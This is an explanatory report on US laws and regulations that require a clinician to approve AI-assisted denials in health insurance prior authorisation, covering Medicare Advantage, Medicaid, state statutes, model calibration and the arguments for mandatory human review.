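# Mandatory human approval of AI decisions in regulated industries: the case of health insurance prior authorisation

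## What is prior authorisation, and what does it mean to require a human's approval?

Prior authorisation is an insurer's decision, made before treatment, on whether it will cover a service that a doctor has requested. Health insurers in the United States require it for many scans, operations, injections and drugs. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on public insurance for people with low incomes, says in its 2026 report, *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization*, that the purpose is to promote appropriate, cost-effective care and reduce wasteful spending. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks as delayed care, burnt-out clinicians and high administrative spending by doctors and insurers.

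Insurers now use software, including artificial intelligence, for parts of prior authorisation. In response, some American laws impose a human-approval mandate, a rule that certain decisions take effect only once a qualified person has approved them, whatever the model's confidence. In health insurance the mandate is commonly one-sided, meaning it covers denials but lets insurers automate approvals.

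### One request, from submission to external review

A hypothetical patient has sciatica, pain that runs down the leg when something, usually a herniated disc, presses on a nerve root in the lower back. Tablets have not helped, so the doctor proposes an epidural steroid injection, which delivers an anti-inflammatory drug into the space around the membrane that encloses the spinal cord and nerve roots. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, requires prior authorisation for this injection in a six-state pilot, according to the American College of Radiology's page *Peripheral Nerve Coverage Policies*. The patient's private plan requires it too.

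The doctor's office sends the insurer a procedure code, a diagnosis code and the supporting records. *Spinal Pain Management*, guidance from CGS Medicare, a company that processes Medicare claims, requires the records for this injection to include a history, a physical examination, imaging that fits the symptoms, and a pain or function score from before treatment. At intake, before anyone judges the medical case for the injection, staff or software check that the patient belongs to the plan, that the service needs authorisation, and that the file is complete.

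A reviewer then compares the file with the plan's written coverage criteria. The Pennsylvania insurer Capital Blue Cross sets out its criteria in *Epidural Steroid Injections for Back Pain*, a policy effective from May 2026. The injection may count as medically necessary when the pain is persistent and at least moderate to severe, short-term relief is the aim, and the sciatica has not responded to at least four weeks of conservative care. The policy's definition of conservative care includes prescription-strength painkillers for several weeks, management of any associated cognitive and behavioural issues, and at least four weeks of physical therapy or a documented reason why the patient could not tolerate it. The reviewer can check some of these criteria by counting weeks, but others require clinical judgement, such as whether the painkillers were at "a dose sufficient to induce a therapeutic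 response".

The insurer approves the request, denies it or asks for more information. Private plans have 15 days to send a written denial with an explanation, or 72 hours in an urgent case, according to *Internal appeals*, a federal guide on HealthCare.gov. A rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services sets a limit of seven calendar days from 2026 for Medicaid and for Medicare Advantage, the Medicare plans that private insurers run (CMS, 2024). The rule also requires the insurers it covers to give a specific reason for each denial, except denials of drugs.

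Suppose the insurer denies the injection because the file documents only two weeks of physical therapy. The doctor can often ask for a peer-to-peer call, a conversation with a clinician who reviews for the insurer, and explain that the patient stopped because the exercises made the pain unbearable. In Medicare's pilot, this call is part of resubmitting the request. Virtix Health, one of the companies that review requests there, says the doctor speaks to a clinician with specialty expertise in the condition. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* shows that the doctor and patient can also go ahead without authorisation, which postpones the coverage decision until the claim stage.

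If the denial stands, a patient in a private plan has 180 days to file an internal appeal, and the insurer has 30 days to decide it when the treatment has not yet happened. The patient can then request an external review by someone independent of the insurer. *External Review*, the companion guide on HealthCare.gov, says this stage is open to any denial that involves medical judgement. The patient has four months to ask, the reviewer has 45 days to decide (72 hours if the case is urgent), and the insurer must by law accept the result. A patient who files on the day of each refusal could wait 90 days for a final answer on a non-urgent injection: 15 for the first decision, 30 for the appeal and 45 for the external review.

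### Utilisation review, medical necessity and adverse determination

Prior authorisation is one form of utilisation review, in which an insurer assesses whether care is medically necessary. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators draft model laws for states to adopt, defines three types by timing in its *Uniform Health Carrier External Review Model Act* (2010). Prospective review takes place before an admission or course of treatment, concurrent review during it, and retrospective review afterwards.

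Under the model act, retrospective review still concerns medical need, while checks on coding, documentation and payment rates belong to ordinary claims processing. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organisation, uses "claims review" more broadly for deciding, usually after care, whether and how much to pay. The timing matters a good deal to the patient, because a wrong refusal before treatment may prevent that treatment, while one made afterwards leaves a disputed bill.

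Medical necessity is the coverage test of whether a service is clinically appropriate for the patient under the plan's criteria. Criteria differ between plans, so two reviewers can reach opposite decisions on the same file without either making a mistake. For example, Capital Blue Cross considers epidural steroid injections investigational for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, and does not cover them. CGS Medicare accepts them for some patients whose leg pain on walking is caused by that narrowing.

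An adverse determination, or "denial" in plain language, is a decision to deny, reduce or end coverage of a service. The 2010 model act ties the term to a review of necessity, appropriateness, setting, level of care or effectiveness. A broader definition in another NAIC model law also includes rescissions, which cancel coverage retroactively, and refusals because the person is not eligible for the plan. A rule that a clinician must decide every "adverse determination" would therefore cover more refusals under the broader definition.

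### Where AI enters, and how common it is

Rogers and Jones's presentation to MACPAC, *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), defines automation as technological tools that "supplement or replace human action or decision making". The oldest such tools in this field are decision trees, in which a programmer writes every branch. For example, a tree might approve a request if the diagnosis is sciatica, the record shows four weeks of therapy, and the pain score is high enough. KFF notes that insurers have used trees like this to generate approvals for some time.

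Machine-learning models instead use patterns in past claims to predict how the insurer would decide a new one. Language models, the newest addition, can read the free text and scanned notes that a decision tree cannot use, pull out the relevant facts, compare them with the criteria and draft a summary or a letter. Doctors' offices use them too. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models, since superseded, on writing request letters for 45 scenarios that physicians had validated. Mean scores on the clinical rubric exceeded 97%, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts, but six kinds of administrative content still had to come from outside the model.

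The fullest count of insurers' AI use is NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Regulators in 16 states sent the questions in October 2024, with answers due by late January 2025. Of the 93 insurers that took part, mostly large ones, 78 (84%) said they use AI or machine learning. This figure covers tasks from marketing to fraud detection, so it does not measure how many insurers use AI in prior authorisation or how often they automate denials. It also counts common statistical regressions as machine learning but leaves out scorecards that follow fixed rules.

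The more specific answers show that far more insurers were using or considering AI for approvals than for denials. Among the 76 insurers that sell individual plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI for prior authorisation approvals, and 29 of those had it in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring it for denials, four of them in production. The survey's executive summary reports that 12% of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations", but five of the nine were still at the research stage. The regulators' summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), shows a similar split for large employers' plans, with 45 insurers for approvals and five for denials.

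These counts are only moderately reliable. Elsewhere in the survey, just 18 companies reported AI in production for prior authorisation, which is hard to reconcile with 29 in the individual market alone. The answers are also nearly two years old. Still, the gap between approval and denial is far too large to be explained by such inconsistencies, and insurers' written comments are consistent with it. One insurer wrote that its model was meant to approve a request or pass it to a person, "NOT to deny authorizations". Mello and colleagues say that starting with approvals is practical because insurers approve most requests, so the clear approvals are numerous and repetitive.

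But AI can affect a denial without issuing it. Insurers told the regulators about tools that check whether records are complete, scan them against clinical criteria, and extract passages for a clinician to read. An insurer could answer "no" to the question about denials and still use software to select much of what the clinician sees before denying a request.

### Confidence, calibration and two rules for the same case

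A decision tree returns only an answer. A machine-learning model usually also returns a score between 0 and 1, called its confidence, which users read as the probability that the answer is right. Only testing can show whether they are right to do so.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. For a perfectly calibrated model,

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

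If a well-calibrated model reports 0.99 confidence on each of 1,000 requests, about 990 of its answers will be right. If only 900 are right, the model is overconfident, since its accuracy on these requests is 90%. An insurer can detect this only by checking the model's answers on cases whose correct outcome it knows.

Calibration has two limits in prior authorisation. It describes a group of cases, so it gives the expected number of errors among the 1,000 but does not identify which patients are affected. It also depends on which answers are counted as right. If those answers are the insurer's past decisions, a calibrated 99% is the chance of matching what the insurer would have decided, which may not be what the patient needed or even what the criteria required. Mello and colleagues warn of this problem when they describe models that treat historical denials as true signals of what is appropriate.

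Confidence-based routing puts the score to work by sending a case to a person only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. A simple way to set the threshold is to compare costs. Let *L* be the harm from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a human review, and assume for the moment that the model is calibrated and that a reviewer would catch every error. Skipping the review then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, so review is worthwhile only when

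(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

With invented figures of $50 for a review and $2,500 for a wrong denial, the confidence threshold for skipping human review is 0.98. If the harm from a wrong denial is $10,000, the threshold rises to 0.995. As long as a review costs something, the threshold is still below certainty, so a sufficiently confident decision goes through without human review.

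In the injection example, the model detects two weeks of physical therapy where the policy requires four, and its confidence that the request fails the criteria is 99%. If requests are routed by a 98% confidence threshold, the system issues the denial without a clinician opening the file. Under a human-approval mandate, the model's output is at most a recommendation, however high its confidence score, and coverage stays undecided until a qualified person decides it.

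| Model's output | Routing with a 98% threshold | One-sided mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the criteria, 99% confident | Approval issues automatically | Approval may issue automatically |
| Meets the criteria, 70% confident | A person decides | The insurer may choose whether a person looks first |
| Fails the criteria, 70% confident | A person decides | A clinician must decide any denial |
| Fails the criteria, 99% confident | Denial issues automatically | A clinician must decide any denial |

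The rules conflict only in the bottom row. Elsewhere, an insurer can combine them by routing approvals by confidence and sending every proposed denial to a clinician. In the bottom row, the mandate gives a clinician a chance to catch the hundredth case, such as a patient who meets the policy's exception because a line in their scanned notes says they couldn't tolerate therapy. The clinician may also miss that line, particularly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking.

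### Approving, monitoring and hearing an appeal

"A human in the loop" can describe quite different jobs, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. When a clinician must approve a denial before it takes effect, there is no denial until the clinician acts. A supervisor who monitors an automated system may have the power to intervene, but the denial goes out unless the supervisor stops it. A person who hears appeals becomes involved only after the denial has taken effect and the patient or doctor has contested it. Only the first role satisfies a human-approval mandate, although an insurer may well employ people in all three.

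The NAIC's survey comes close to measuring this. It asked insurers what share of their algorithms, excluding regressions, fell into each of four categories: automation (no human intervention), augmentation (the model suggests an answer and a person decides), support (the model provides information but doesn't suggest a decision) and other. Of the 84 responses, 54 reported no automation, 21 reported 5% and two reported 75%. The question covered all of a company's AI, so the figures don't show who decides prior authorisation requests. One insurer also objected that the question didn't specify whether to weigh decisions by number or impact. A company that counted by number could truthfully report 5% automation even if that 5% included its most consequential decisions.

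Appeals put a person into the process whether or not the first decision was automated, and external review adds one whom the insurer does not control. Human approval before a decision is issued can still matter, because an appeal reaches only the denials that somebody contests, and Mello and colleagues report that patients and doctors appeal only a small fraction of denials.

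## What do health insurance rules require a person to do?

The requirement that a clinician decide denials mostly predates insurers' use of AI. California kept its earlier provisions when it added rules on AI in 2024, so both appear in California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). Subdivision (e) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. Subdivision (d), which covers approvals, refers simply to "health plan personnel". When a plan refuses a request, it must also give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. These provisions date from about 2000, when the likely alternative to a physician was a clerk or a nurse with a checklist.

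Private accreditation bodies divide the work similarly. URAC, which began in 1990 as an accreditor of utilisation review companies, allows staff without clinical training to collect and screen information, and a nurse or similar clinician to approve a request after a first clinical review. Only a peer reviewer, usually a physician, may refuse a request on clinical grounds. NCQA, which accredits health plans, requires a physician or other appropriate professional to review denials based on medical necessity. Many states recognise accreditation, though it is not itself law.

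A long-standing federal rule on Medicare peer review also separates clinical from clerical questions. When reviewers check a hospital's payment category, physicians must decide questions about diagnoses and procedures, while people with relevant training review technical coding issues, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

Most of these rules are one-sided mandates, which require a qualified person to act before a denial takes effect but not before a full approval does. Nobody wrote them with software in mind, but insurers could later automate the clerk's work and some of the nurse's without any change to the rules, while denials stayed with the physician.

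That distinction is harder to apply to decisions that fall between approval and denial. In the sciatica example, the insurer might authorise one injection when the doctor asked for two, or send the file back for more notes and leave the patient waiting another week. A clinician has to be involved in these decisions only if the rule covers modifications and delays as well as denials.

### Medicare Advantage: a clinician reviews before the plan refuses

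For Medicare Advantage, the main provision is 42 CFR 422.566(d). In the version published by FindLaw, a legal reference site, it applies when a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request on grounds of medical necessity, for example by authorising only one of two requested injections. A physician or other appropriate health professional with a current, unrestricted licence must review the decision before the plan issues it, so a later appeal can't substitute for this review.

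A 2023 rule tightened the reviewer's qualifications by requiring expertise in the medical discipline relevant to the requested service, according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *CMS Finalizes CY 2024 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2023). A plan would therefore struggle to justify having a dermatologist review a request for a spinal injection.

Paragraph (d) requires a clinician's review only when the plan expects to refuse a request, so it doesn't require one for approvals. The clinician must *review* the decision, but the paragraph doesn't expressly require them to make it or agree with it. It also doesn't expressly forbid the plan from overriding the clinician's objection, although doing so would put the plan in an awkward position, particularly on appeal.

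A second provision, 42 CFR 422.101(c), governs the grounds for the decision. The current text, in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, requires plans to base medical necessity decisions on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, and to involve the plan's medical director where appropriate. The provision was part of the same 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2023) and doesn't mention AI. In the sciatica example, the plan would have to consider the line in the notes about therapy being too painful, whether a person or an AI system reads the file first.

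CMS explained how this applies to software in a memo to plans, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (February 2024). Plans may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, but they must make sure it complies with the rules. An algorithm doesn't comply if it bases decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations or notes.

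The memo's main example is care after a hospital stay. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing facility. The plan may use the prediction for planning, but it can't end coverage on day 14 just because the model predicted that date. Before ending coverage, it has to reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. A plan also may not rely on AI alone to refuse a hospital admission or downgrade it to an observation stay, in which the hospital monitors the patient without formally admitting them.

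CMS also restricts the criteria that software can apply. A plan must publish any internal criteria it uses, and AI may not change them over time or add unpublished ones. A model trained on past denials could break this rule by learning to recommend denial for a combination of diagnoses that no published policy mentions. A clinician who sees only the recommendation might not notice that it relies on an unpublished criterion.

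The memo interprets existing regulations and mostly concerns the grounds for a decision. The requirement for a clinician comes from 42 CFR 422.566(d). The memo and that regulation both apply to Medicare's private plans. The WISeR pilot, which brings AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, has its own terms.

### Medicaid: an expert individual decides, but not in every programme

Most states pay private managed care plans to cover some or all of their Medicaid members. Under 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3), an individual with appropriate expertise in the patient's medical, behavioural health or long-term care needs must make any decision by these plans to deny a request or to authorise less than the doctor asked for in amount, duration or scope. Unlike the Medicare Advantage provision, this rule requires the person to make the decision as well as review it. But it is less strict about who that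 person is, since they need not be a physician or even a licensed clinician.

Like the Medicare provisions, the Medicaid regulation doesn't mention automation. Some states and plans told MACPAC they were reluctant to automate because they had no federal guidance. Interviewees also stressed that their tools did not deny requests and that a person reviewed every denial. Clearer rules might therefore lead to more automation, at least of approvals.

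The commission made four recommendations in its June 2026 report to Congress:

- The federal health department should have CMS issue guidance that 438.210(b)(3) requires a person to "review and authorize" every medical necessity denial, including those an automated system proposes. The guidance should add that automation may not make such denials alone, that each must rest on the individual patient's needs, and that the existing rules on denials apply whether or not a plan uses automation.
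- CMS should amend a separate regulation, 42 CFR 440.230, to impose the same kind of requirement on fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays doctors and hospitals directly.
- CMS should issue guidance on using existing reviews and annual reports to oversee plans' automation.
- States should write disclosure of automation into their contracts with plans.

MACPAC published these final recommendations on June 15 (AHA, *MACPAC recommends improvements to oversight of Medicaid managed care organizations*, 2026). But MACPAC only advises, so they have no legal force unless CMS and the states act on them. The first is for an official interpretation of an existing rule, while the second requires a change to the regulations, which usually takes much longer. Until that change, fee-for-service Medicaid has no equivalent federal requirement that an expert make the denial, although a state may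 impose one.

MACPAC's first recommendation is also narrower than the regulation it interprets. The regulation covers "any decision to deny a service authorization request", but the proposed guidance would cover only denials based on medical necessity. Plans also refuse requests because the provider is out of network or the form is incomplete. The guidance would leave open whether software may issue those refusals, even though the regulation's wording seems to cover them.

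### What the states have added

Congress has passed no significant legislation on AI in healthcare, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), a law firm's review of the year's new acts. States have passed their own laws instead, often borrowing from CMS's memo. These laws apply mainly to state-regulated insurance, because federal law pre-empts much state regulation of employers' self-funded plans.

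Washington's rules are among the most detailed. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed both chambers with no votes against, sets rules on who may deny requests and what information AI must consider. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) is broadly similar but places more emphasis on records. It requires insurers to tell regulators where they use AI in the review process, what the human oversight consists of and how they keep audit information. Insurers must also disclose "whether a human must approve an adverse determination", which is odd because the next subsection requires human approval for denials based on medical necessity.

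According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Utah's act doesn't prohibit AI in utilisation management but requires the person who makes an adverse decision to use independent medical judgement. That person may not rely solely on "recommendations from any other source", which would include a model's. Arizona's HB 2175 places nearly the same duty on an insurer's medical director, who must individually review each medical necessity denial.

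The table compares eight laws. "Modify" usually means authorising something different from, or less than, what the doctor requested. "Downcode" means paying a claim under a cheaper billing code than the one submitted.

| Law | Who must decide or review | Actions covered | May software approve? | Disclosure and oversight | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician, or licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Deny, delay, modify | Arguable | Written policies describe the tools' use and oversight; available to the public on request | January 1, 2025 |
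| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make the decision, "wholly or partly" | Adverse determinations | Not barred | Regulator may audit the system's use | September 1, 2025, for plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer's medical director | Deny a request or a claim | Not addressed | No AI-specific disclosure | July 1, 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed physician or health professional | Deny; AI also may not be the sole means to delay or modify | Yes, expressly | Reviewer's credentials in denial notices; share of denials aided by AI reported to regulator | June 11, 2026; some sections January 1, 2027 |
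| Indiana HB 1271 | Healthcare professional reviews the medical record | Downcode | Not addressed | Silverboard and colleagues list none | July 1, 2026 |
| Alabama SB 63 | AI may not be the sole basis | Deny | AI may assist | Annual certification to regulator | October 1, 2026 |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | Licensed clinician or other competent regulated professional | Deny | Yes, expressly | Uses of AI and human oversight reported to regulators | January 1, 2027 |
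| Utah SB 319 | Individual using independent medical judgement | Adverse prior authorisation decisions | Not barred | Use of AI disclosed to regulator and on insurer's website | January 1, 2027 |

Indiana's law differs from the others because it concerns payment after treatment. It covers downcoding, as when a doctor bills for a complex visit and the insurer's software recodes it as a simple one. Indiana requires a healthcare professional to look at the medical record for downcoding, whereas Medicare's older peer review rule gives technical coding issues to trained coders. Silverboard and colleagues note that the act also bars doctors from using AI to submit claims unless they or a billing professional review the claims.

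The laws also differ on delay. California bars software from delaying care on grounds of medical necessity, whereas Colorado's human-approval clause mentions only denials. Suppose software returns the sciatica file and asks for two more weeks of therapy notes. A Colorado insurer could say that it has denied nothing, but a California insurer would have to argue that the request was administrative. That argument is plausible when the software asks for a missing membership number, but much less plausible when it asks for evidence that the treatment is necessary.

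The laws also define the technology differently. SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", including a decision tree. Washington defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, which would exclude a decision tree. However, its act separately prohibits using "algorithms" without human review to deny care for lack of medical necessity, so the tree can't deny the injection on its own. It might be able to delay the injection, because the sentence about delay mentions only AI.

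### "Not the sole basis" and "only a physician may decide"

These laws contain two different kinds of rule, although news reports tend to describe them all as bans on AI denials. One limits the grounds for a decision by prohibiting the use of AI as the *sole basis* for a denial, while the other limits who has the authority to decide by allowing *only a licensed physician* to do so.

If a claims clerk confirms the 99%-confident recommendation to refuse the injection, the insurer can argue that AI was not the sole basis for the denial, because a person took part. The clerk's confirmation would plainly break a rule that only physicians may make the decision. An insurer might even remove the clerk, combine the model's output with a fixed rule that counts weeks of therapy, and argue that the denial had two bases, although no person had seen the file. A court might well reject that argument, but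 the insurer could not make it at all under a rule that specifies who must decide.

For this reason, a rule that AI may not be the "sole basis" for a denial is usually weaker protection than a rule that a physician must decide. The exception is when a physician signs a denial after reading only the model's recommendation. This satisfies the rule that a physician must decide, but it appears to violate the "sole basis" rule, because the physician had no other ground for the denial.

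Several states require a clinician to make the decision and also regulate how the clinician reaches it. In Washington, only a licensed clinician may deny a request, AI may not be "the sole means" of denying it, and the clinician must consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. California requires its clinicians to consider the same material. Arizona and Utah bar clinicians from relying "solely" on AI in their own reasoning, which rules out simply signing off on its recommendation. A clinician who gives the recommendation great weight but also reads the notes has not relied on it solely. Silverboard and colleagues describe Utah's standard as judgement "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations", which is stronger than the wording that National Law Review quotes.

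Colorado's rule is harder to classify. An insurer may not issue a medical necessity denial "solely on the output" of an AI system without a qualified professional's review and approval. Read literally, the rule requires approval only if the denial rests solely on AI, so an insurer that added a second automated check might claim to be exempt. That reading is hard to defend because, in the act's opening declaration, the Colorado General Assembly states that it aims to prohibit automated systems from making adverse coverage decisions without qualified human review.

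Texas has the strictest wording of the eight. It bars a system from making an adverse determination even "partly", which could cover a model that recommends a denial for a physician to confirm. The act allows automated systems for administrative support and fraud detection, but a model-written clinical summary that steers the physician towards refusal doesn't clearly fit either category, so insurers in Texas have reason to be cautious about using one.

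Even laws that allow only clinicians to issue denials vary in how closely they connect the clinician to the decision. Washington requires the denial notice to give the qualifications of the provider who had "clinical oversight over the determination". That phrase could describe either the person who read the file or a supervisor who did not read it. The first reading is more natural because the act separately requires that only a clinician may deny a request.

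### May software approve a request?

The Washington State Legislature explicitly allows algorithms to "process and approve" requests but requires human review for denials. Colorado permits AI to assist with "expedited approvals". According to National Law Review, Georgia's new act, which takes effect in January 2027, lets AI "participate in decision-making processes" but requires a person to conduct a review, with a clinical peer taking part, before any adverse determination.

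California's position is less certain because two sentences in paragraph (k)(2) of SB 1120 don't quite match. Under the first, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, but approval isn't mentioned. The second reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed clinician. Approving the injection because it meets the criteria looks like a determination that it is medically necessary, so on a strict reading a clinician would have to make that decision too.

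The legislature's summary of the bill gives this reading some support, because it lists approval alongside the other decisions when it describes existing law as letting a clinician "approve, modify, delay, or deny" requests. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), doesn't settle the matter, because it repeats both sentences without discussing approvals separately.

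The more permissive reading still seems better. The second sentence refers back to subdivision (e), which restricts only denials and modifications, and subdivision (d) is plainly written on the assumption that plan personnel will approve requests. If every positive finding needed a clinician, a clerk who approved a routine scan from a checklist would also be breaking the law, and the legislature gave no sign that it meant to end that practice. The legislature also required the tool to base "its determination" on the patient's clinical history, which would be strange if software could never determine anything. This is weaker evidence, though, because (k)(2) applies "notwithstanding" the paragraph that contains the requirement.

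Washington expressly permits insurers to automate approvals, while in California they have only a good argument that the law allows it. A cautious insurer could therefore be less willing to automate approvals in California, even if both states would treat its denials in nearly the same way.

### The insurers' pledge

Insurers have also voluntarily promised that people will review denials. In June 2025 dozens of them signed a six-part pledge to improve prior authorisation, which federal health officials announced. On denials, the industry's trade group, AHIP (2025), affirms in a letter that medical professionals will "continue" to review all requests that plans don't approve for clinical reasons, and calls this "a standard already in place". Insurers also promised to give more electronic approvals in real time. Like the laws, the pledge requires human review for denials but not for approvals.

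By the insurers' own account, this commitment required no change in practice. The term "medical professionals" includes more than physicians, and the insurers did not promise that a reviewer would share the treating doctor's specialty, as NewsNation's *Health insurers promise to improve coverage reviews that prompt delays and complaints* pointed out. CMS cannot enforce the pledge as it could a regulation, according to Roll Call's *Major insurers pledge to improve preauthorization* (2025).

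A year later the results were mixed and hard to check. KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (July 2026) reported that some insurers would not do everything they had promised. Eight of the original signatories had not joined an April update on electronic submission standards, although one of them, EmblemHealth, said in late June that it would. AHIP said plans had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorisations, an 11% reduction, but it didn't say which services were involved or break the figure down by insurer.

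The eight had held back from a technology standard, so none of this shows that insurers abandoned clinician review. There is also no good public evidence that they kept up that review. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, had spoken of "public dashboards" to track the pledge, but KFF Health News found that none existed. Greg Murphy, a physician and Republican congressman who had appeared at the launch, said the pledge had "no teeth". He and a patient advocate suspected that insurers were increasingly using AI to generate denials, but the article gives no figures to confirm or refute this.

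## Why require a person even when the model is confident?

Under a human-approval mandate, a person must approve a denial even when the model's confidence score is 99%. Confidence-based routing would let the same denial go out without human review. Lawmakers and scholars give four main reasons for requiring a person: the confidence score may be misleading, someone should be accountable for the denial, the insurer owes the patient individual consideration, and clinicians have limited time, which restricts how many denials an insurer can issue. A better model would weaken some of these reasons much more than others.

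### Reliability

The argument from reliability needs three premises:

1. An insurer should let a model deny care alone only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether the denial is right for the patient.
2. Confidence is not a good enough guide, because it can be miscalibrated, can fail on unusual patients, and measures how the submitted file fits the criteria, not what the patient needs.
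3. A clinician who reads the file will catch enough of the remaining errors to justify the cost.
4. Therefore a clinician should decide every denial, however confident the model is.

There is good evidence that language models' confidence does not reliably match their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared two versions of Llama, an openly available model, on questions about patients'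 records. Their accuracy was almost the same, 95.7% and 95.0%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 12 percentage points for one and 4 for the other.

An insurer can correct much of this by testing a model on its own cases and adjusting the confidence scores. But an adjustment that is right on average can still leave errors concentrated in one type of patient. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was slightly underconfident overall. Yet on ambiguous cases with signs of both Alzheimer's-type disease and depression, it was right in four of nine trials, with a mean confidence of 73%. This shows that errors can cluster, though nine trials is very few. It doesn't show that they cluster where a model is nearly certain, since a 98% threshold would probably have sent these cases to a person anyway.

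An analysis of SB 1120 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes an older and more worrying example, in which a hospital model learned from the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict which new patients were at greatest risk. The model recommended outpatient care for people with asthma, because in the records they died of pneumonia less often than other patients. They died less often because hospitals automatically gave them more intensive care. A calibration test on the same records could easily have missed the problem, since the statistical pattern was real.

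Models also often fail to detect when a file lacks the information needed for a decision. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (2026), six models applied South Korea's coverage rules to 222 cases. They correctly identified 86.5% to 98.6% of the eligible and ineligible cases, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of those that couldn't be determined from the file. Such a model might deny the sciatica patient's injection when it should have requested the reason the physical therapy stopped after two weeks.

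Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, argues in his office's *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act* that an algorithm doesn't fully know a patient's history and needs. The insurer's clinician doesn't either, since they have usually never met the patient and read the same file. The clinician can notice a gap in the file and phone the patient's doctor, but this advantage only helps if they use it.

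The best objection to requiring a person is that a clinician may not catch enough errors. Human reviewers make mistakes and disagree, and a well-tested model might err less. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, describes software that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human review may not account for the whole improvement, and a 44% error rate is terrible either way.

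*Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?* (Lenert, Lane and Wehbe, 2023) proposes models that reflect the judgements of expert panels that include patient representatives. Such a model could plausibly do better than a hurried reviewer. However, Mello and colleagues report that many insurers don't document the accuracy of their models or test them for bias, so few can claim to have the well-tested model that the objection assumes. Michelle Mello also warns, in KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, that AI trained on current decisions could "replicate a bad human system", which is a reason to distrust both the models and the human reviewers they learned from.

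The reliability argument therefore supports a mandate while nobody has shown that the model alone does at least as well as the model with a reviewer, but it would be much weaker if somebody did.

### Responsibility

1. Someone should answer personally for a wrongful denial, because personal consequences encourage care.
2. A licensing board can discipline a clinician, and a patient can sometimes sue one, but nobody can discipline or sue a model.
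3. Therefore a licensed clinician should make each denial.

This argument leaves out the insurer, which can also be held accountable for its decisions. California's regulators, for instance, can already fine a plan that breaks the utilisation review rules. The argument therefore works only if the company's liability is not enough. That seems a reasonable assumption, since an insurer may treat fines as a business expense, while a clinician who could lose their licence has a reason to refuse a denial that the employer would like.

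The main danger is that the clinician takes the blame for a decision they did not control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and the people behind it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

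A clinician who reviews denials could be in a similar position. The insurer chooses the model, the criteria, what the summary contains and how many files the clinician must finish each day. If a denial turns out to be wrong, the insurer can point out that a licensed physician made the decision.

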